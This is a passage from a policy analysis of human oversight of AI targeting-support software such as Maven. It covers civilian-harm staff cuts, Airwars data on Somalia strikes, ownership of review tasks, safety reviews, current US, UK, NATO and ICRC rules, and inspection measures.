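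The centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and Centcom's team from ten to one, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which summarises reporting by The Intercept. Those left at the centre are not allowed to investigate the Minab strike. ProPublica's Megan Rose told NPR that Centcom had lost its whole team and that all the commanders Hegseth polled about the cuts had opposed them.

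The Inspector General concluded that the department may be failing to comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief did not accept that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance. At a House hearing in May 2026, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said that some of the disruption came from restructuring, but Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, told him that the department was breaking the law. The Intercept (2026) reported that a former official at the centre called the Inspector General's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Just Security notes concerns about the political independence of the Inspector General's office. Those concerns make the report's criticisms more credible, since an office under political pressure would have had reason to soften them.

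At the end of August 2026, about two dozen of the programme's more than 150 experts remained. A proposal to restore the number to about 70 was waiting for Hegseth's approval, according to *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026).

Even 70 people would have to relearn much of what their predecessors knew, because experts who leave take with them the reasons behind a rule. Ordinary military postings cause similar losses on a smaller scale. Every register entry should therefore belong to a post as well as a named person, so that the duty passes to a successor. It should also link to the review that produced it. Otherwise a new officer may delete the line about autumn pipe because it looks pointless.

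Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon has also developed an AI assistant to speed up some of this work. According to Truthout, military personnel also use Maven to assess the civilian environment around targets. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports a defence official's claim that Maven offers a "better layer of protection". Maven might find patterns that a small staff would miss, but it could also repeat the target list's mistakes if both use the same database.

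### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Outcome records could in principle show whether a new system has made strikes safer. Airwars published an attempt to find out in November 2026, which Shabibi (2026) describes in *Maven's dawn*. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition models in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia. Airwars compared alleged US strikes in the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the version in The Intercept, is the source of the figures below, except for the last row, which is derived from the first two.

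| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. Maven may still have contributed to those 35 deaths, because one of its purposes is to find more targets.

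The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker. The share with reported civilian harm rose from about 14% (9 of 64 strikes) to at least 20% (31 of 153). If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four.

Other changes came at about the same time as Maven. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and the administration loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more widely. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a separate investigation of Airwars data from four countries, which linked civilian casualties to the rules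 for authorising strikes and found that night strikes caused the largest share.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to claims that it did, but a modest improvement could easily go undetected in these data. The data also do not show that Maven caused the increase, or how often it was wrong in Somalia. Manson reports that the first models detected less than 30 percent of objects correctly in new terrain, but they may have done better in Somalia because developers had first trained them on drone video from there.

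Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. The Intercept's article included no response from the Pentagon. The military keeps secret which strikes used Maven. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that Africa Command, which runs the air campaign in Somalia, stopped sharing its casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025.

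An internal review could do better if every strike had a provenance record, because reviewers could compare strikes made with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. The comparison would still be imperfect, because staff may turn to Maven for the hardest targets. It would also leave out the nominations that people stopped, so reviewers would need the override log.

They would also need a reliable account of who died. For 2025, the US military accepted responsibility for killing 153 civilians in three incidents in Yemen, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars had referred all three incidents to the military, and had documented at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents. A command that cannot receive outside reports may therefore miss many of its mistakes. According to Truthout, Southern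 Command told Airwars that it lacked the infrastructure to handle such reports.

After reports that 10 to 12 civilians had died near the Somali town of Jamaame in November 2025, Africa Command confirmed it had carried out strikes in the area but found the evidence insufficient to link them to the deaths. It requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its responsibility must be more likely than not, UA.News reports in *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*. That standard may be reasonable for accepting responsibility, but it is too high for deciding whether to examine an assumption. If there is a 30 percent chance that a strike killed ten civilians because the software misread something, the unit should find out what the software displayed.

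Even a complete casualty record would not show which part of the process had failed. During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the error was assuming that the people in the vehicle were a threat. Maven had detected the vehicle correctly, so a review that scored only its detections would count the strike as a success.

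## Assigning responsibility and checking that oversight works

Marks, registers and exercises lapse when everyone assumes that somebody else is looking after them. In the Minab school case, apparently nobody had the job of correcting the outdated record. Each task needs one owner, and somebody outside the unit has to check that the owners do the work.

Human control is weak partly because militaries have not specified what the people involved should achieve, as Bode argues in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025). Possible goals include keeping someone accountable, correcting the system, stopping it in an emergency and deliberately slowing decisions down. An operator expected to correct the truck model needs the raw video and several minutes, while one expected to stop a strike in an emergency needs a direct line to the pilot. An operator who is there only to take the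 blame can do so without any of these, but will probably not catch errors.

### One owner for each task

It makes sense to give a task to whoever can see it going wrong and has the authority to fix it.

| Task | Owner | What the others contribute |
|---|---|---|
| AI marks | Integrator | The developer supplies the model's name, version and test results. Analysts record their own checks. |
| Assumption register | Operating unit, with a named post for each entry | The developer discloses the training data and known failures. The integrator lists the data sources. |
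| Warning thresholds | Commander | The integrator measures how many warnings each setting produces. Operators report useless ones. |
| Training | Operating unit | The developer supplies real failures for exercises. The commander frees the time and takes part. |
| Withdrawal from use | Commander, but the owner of a register entry can suspend use at once | The developer repairs and re-tests the system. The integrator provides a way to work without it. |

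The integrator should be responsible for preserving the marks that show AI use, because marks usually get lost between systems and the integrator builds the connections. The unit should keep the register of assumptions, because it can see local conditions that the developer can't. The commander should set the warning threshold rather than leave it to a company, because setting it means deciding how many mistakes to tolerate.

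Withdrawing the software is the hardest task to assign, because the commander who decides whether to switch it off also needs the targets it proposes. The owner of a register entry should therefore be able to suspend the affected use immediately, and the commander should have to give written reasons and evidence to restore it. A suspension can be narrow; after the near miss in the farmyard, for example, the unit could have stopped using truck flags and kept everything else running. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that a suspended system stay out of use until developers have modified it and it has passed new tests and a new review. Units also need to practise working without the software so that commanders are willing to withdraw it.

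Adding a second overseer can weaken oversight. Gaube and colleagues applied a template for documenting oversight to four civilian cases: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles exposed a risk that neither of the two official overseers would take responsibility.

### Duties between developer and user

When software fails, people usually blame "design faults" or "user error". *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) argues that this overlooks the integrators, who have to tell developers how people will use a system and users what its output means. The article concerns AI advice on whether to go to war, but a targeting headquarters also needs someone to do this work.

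Müller and colleagues give an example from 1942, when the Japanese navy kept using the codeword "AF" for Midway. American codebreakers suspected this and arranged a false message saying the island was short of water. The Japanese soon reported in their own signals that "AF" was short of water. Müller and colleagues attribute the failure to poor integration, because better-taught users would have changed their codewords. The example is imperfect, since the Americans had also partly broken the cipher, but it shows that careless use can compromise a well-engineered system.

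Something similar may have happened with Maven, which some staff reportedly expected to flag outdated intelligence. An integrator could have given operators one page, in their own language, on what the software did not check, then tested whether they understood it.

Müller and colleagues also rate developers, integrators and users on ten areas of responsible AI use, based on their own experience of working with AI experts rather than a survey. They rate developers poorly on understanding a system's purpose and politics, and users poorly on interpreting its outputs. They rate both developers and integrators poorly on planning for emergencies, which is a reason not to make either responsible for withdrawing a system.

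Integrators who notice a problem may be afraid to raise it, because a senior officer can overrule them or end a contractor's job. Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory induction training, minimum standards for the role, contract terms that reflect its importance for safety, and regular facilitated discussions with users. Sending an integrator's written objections to an outside inspector as well as to the commander would also help.

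### A safety review before use

Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, make four recommendations for decision-support systems:

- Trained experts should review a system's safety before anyone uses it. The review can end in a decision not to proceed. If the system goes ahead, the reviewers should name the events that would trigger a reassessment.
- The review should cover security, trust and liability as well as technical faults.
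- The organisation should document what the system does and what the people do, make sure that those responsible understand it, and train the people who work with the system.
- States should consider policies that support safety, possibly including an independent regulator to check the reviews and make sure that the agreed precautions are in place. Controls on nuclear technology could serve as a model.

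They were writing about decisions to go to war. Their imagined system combines sensor warnings with intelligence and media reports and proposes strategies, partly using data collected in peacetime. Nobody could test it realistically until a leader acted on its advice. Targeting is easier to test because, as Müller and colleagues point out, a state decides once to start a war but makes many decisions to use force during it. A unit can run the truck model on hundreds of trucks and find out later what they were. Reviewers of a targeting system can therefore demand measured error rates, while reviewers of the imagined system would have to rely mostly on argument. But experts can't review each of a thousand targets a day, so they have to review the system and how the unit uses it.

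Assaad and Williams worry that because data reaches a system with different delays, a recommendation may combine information from several past moments and not match the situation at any of them. This applies directly to targeting, as when the depot summary put a two-year-old report beside that morning's video.

They let the reviewers decide what should trigger a reassessment. For the truck model, obvious triggers are a new version, region, task or data source, and the failure of an assumption that nominations depend on. The ICRC recommends re-testing when a system's use or function changes, or when reviews of real operations show that results fall short of expectations. It also wants users to know the limits of the tests, including whether a system has run only in simulation.

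If developers can retrain a model within hours, the unit cannot fully review every update. It could instead test each new version on a fixed set of old cases and reserve full reviews for a new task, region or type of data. Small updates can still add up to a very different model, so the unit should also do a full review at set intervals, perhaps every six months.

An independent regulator would be harder to bring into targeting. It could license a system before an operation and audit the records afterwards, but it could not approve individual strikes. It would need security clearances, technical staff and the power to suspend a system. A command could ignore a regulator that lacked this power, much as the Pentagon's policy chief rejected the Inspector General's call for a plan to comply with the civilian-harm policy.

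### What current rules require

Most official rules on military AI concern weapons or state general principles. US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires reviews to ensure that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version covers only weapon systems, so software that just proposes the depot as a target falls outside it. But the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that finds possible targets and points them out to an operator, so the same truck model could be covered when built into a launcher but not when used in a headquarters.

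In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update this policy, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Bloomberg describes the update as concerning autonomy in weapons and does not mention extending the policy to decision support.

The US joint targeting doctrine revised that April does cover decision support. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished text, which foresees a shift from humans starting each action to AI starting actions while a human monitors. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

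The UK's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI throughout the Ministry of Defence, a wider scope than the US directive's. It is an internal instruction, not a law that outsiders can enforce. NATO's six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation.

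In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the secretary-general to collect views on it. The ICRC's submission was one of the replies.

| Rule | Covers decision support? | Binding? | Disclosure, assumptions or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 36 | Yes, where it affects how weapons are used, in the ICRC's view | On states that ratified it | None; requires a legal review of new weapons and methods |
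| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only as part of a weapon system | Inside the Pentagon | Training; data sources that staff can audit |
| US targeting doctrine (2026) | Yes | Guides US forces, but commanders use judgement | Caution about over-reliance |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Yes | Inside the Ministry of Defence | Training; staff must understand outputs |
| NATO's principles (2021) | Yes | No, a political commitment | Explainability and traceability |
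| UN resolution 79/239 (2024) | Yes | No | Mainly a request for views |
| ICRC recommendations (2025) | Yes | No | Age and weighting of data, limits of tests, training |

The ICRC's recommendations come closest to requiring marks on AI use and a register, but states don't have to follow them. The ICRC also holds that the legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I must consider users' tendencies, such as automation bias. That reading would have more force than the recommendations, but states may not accept it, and the United States has not ratified the protocol.

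General principles also allow very weak control. A headquarters can truthfully report that a person approved every strike, even if that person had only seconds for each. Bode calls the commitment to human control a soft legal norm whose content comes from what militaries do. After studying air-defence systems, loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and decision-support systems, she concludes that states have gradually come to accept reduced human control as appropriate, without deciding to.

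### What an inspector should look for

An inspector can learn a lot by tracing one randomly chosen approved nomination back to its sources. Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions for oversight that the inspector can use as questions. Did the operator have the right information, notice the warning signs and interpret them correctly? Did the operator have the authority and skill to act, and a workable way to do so at the time? If the operator lacked the authority, the skill or a workable way to act, more training in spotting pipe trucks won't help.

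The inspector then needs figures for the whole unit. Each of the measures below is easy to manipulate, so each needs a second check.

| Measure | Warning sign | How a unit could game it | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with intact marks | Facts in target folders without an origin or date | Software stamps "human-reviewed" on everything | Ask the named reviewer what they looked at |
| Overdue register entries | Expired entries still support nominations | Owners extend the dates without new evidence | Compare each renewal with the date of its evidence |
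| Override rate | Close to 0 or 100 percent, or very different between shifts | The unit changes the settings so that fewer warnings appear | Count warnings per 1,000 nominations |
| Review time per case | Reviews shorter than the video that the reviewer had to watch | Reviewers leave files open | Check which evidence they opened |
| Exercise detection scores | Operators catch failures but reject many sound outputs | The unit sends its best people or rehearses the test | Pick people from the duty roster and bring new injects |
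| Lessons closed | No change to a screen, register entry or exercise | The unit records fewer lessons or closes them with a reminder | Rerun an inject from a closed lesson |

A modest sample is enough for the first measure. If 60 randomly chosen outputs all have intact marks, the inspector can be about 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent of all outputs have broken marks. The inspector has to choose the sample, because a unit might choose outputs it knows are properly marked.

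An average review time can hide careless reviews. If a unit reports an average of ten minutes across 100 nominations, it may have spent 91 minutes on each of ten difficult cases and one minute on each of the other 90. The median, one minute, better represents the unit's usual review time.

Override rates are just as easy to misread. Suppose 1,000 nominations produce 400 warnings in March and operators override 200, or 50 percent. In April the unit makes the warnings less sensitive, so another 1,000 nominations produce only 40, of which operators override four. The override rate has fallen to 10 percent, but operators also received 360 fewer warnings. Unless the unit can show that the missing warnings were useless, the inspector should treat April as the worse month.

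Inspectors should also find out how the unit judges its staff. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. An operator appraised on nominations per shift has a reason to ignore warnings, however good the training was.

None of the experiments with operators tested whether units that score well on these measures make fewer wrong strikes. The scores are best used to decide where to look for problems. If they become pass marks, units will work on improving their scores rather than their oversight.

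### Do the checks cost too much time?

Commanders can object that oversight slows them down, and that delays in war also kill people. A rocket launcher may fire and drive away while an analyst looks for a second image, and an enemy with fewer checks may strike first. The US targeting doctrine treats faster operations as a main benefit of AI and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems.

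The usual reply is that staff can do most of the work before the operation. Suppose a headquarters has 600 fixed sites on its list, and each one needs 30 minutes to compare its record with current imagery and ten minutes to look for civilians just before the strike. Doing all of this during the operation would take 400 hours, but comparing the records beforehand would leave only 100. Some of the comparisons will go out of date, but repeating them for one site in ten would bring the total to only 130 hours. Staff also write the register, set the thresholds and train the operators in advance.

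If enough reviewers work in parallel, a ten-minute check delays each strike by ten minutes but barely changes the number of targets a force can attack in a day. The delay hardly matters for a building, but it may be too long for a mobile launcher. The ICRC recommends keeping what armed forces call tactical patience, which can mean slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought. It also argues that faster operations increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation, which endangers soldiers as well as civilians.

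Preparation helps less with targets that appear during the fighting. Staff can't verify a truck before it appears, although operators who have practised with pipe trucks will judge it faster when it does. A prepared list also runs out. US forces can't have prepared months ahead for every target they hit in the first weeks of the war on Iran. Once the list runs out, a headquarters without enough reviewers has to attack fewer targets or accept more mistakes.

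The objection is therefore convincing for a launcher about to fire on troops. It is much weaker for a fixed building in a town, such as the school in Minab, where an analyst could have done most of the checking weeks before the war. But this requires having analysts available in peacetime, as the slow update of the North Korean target records showed.
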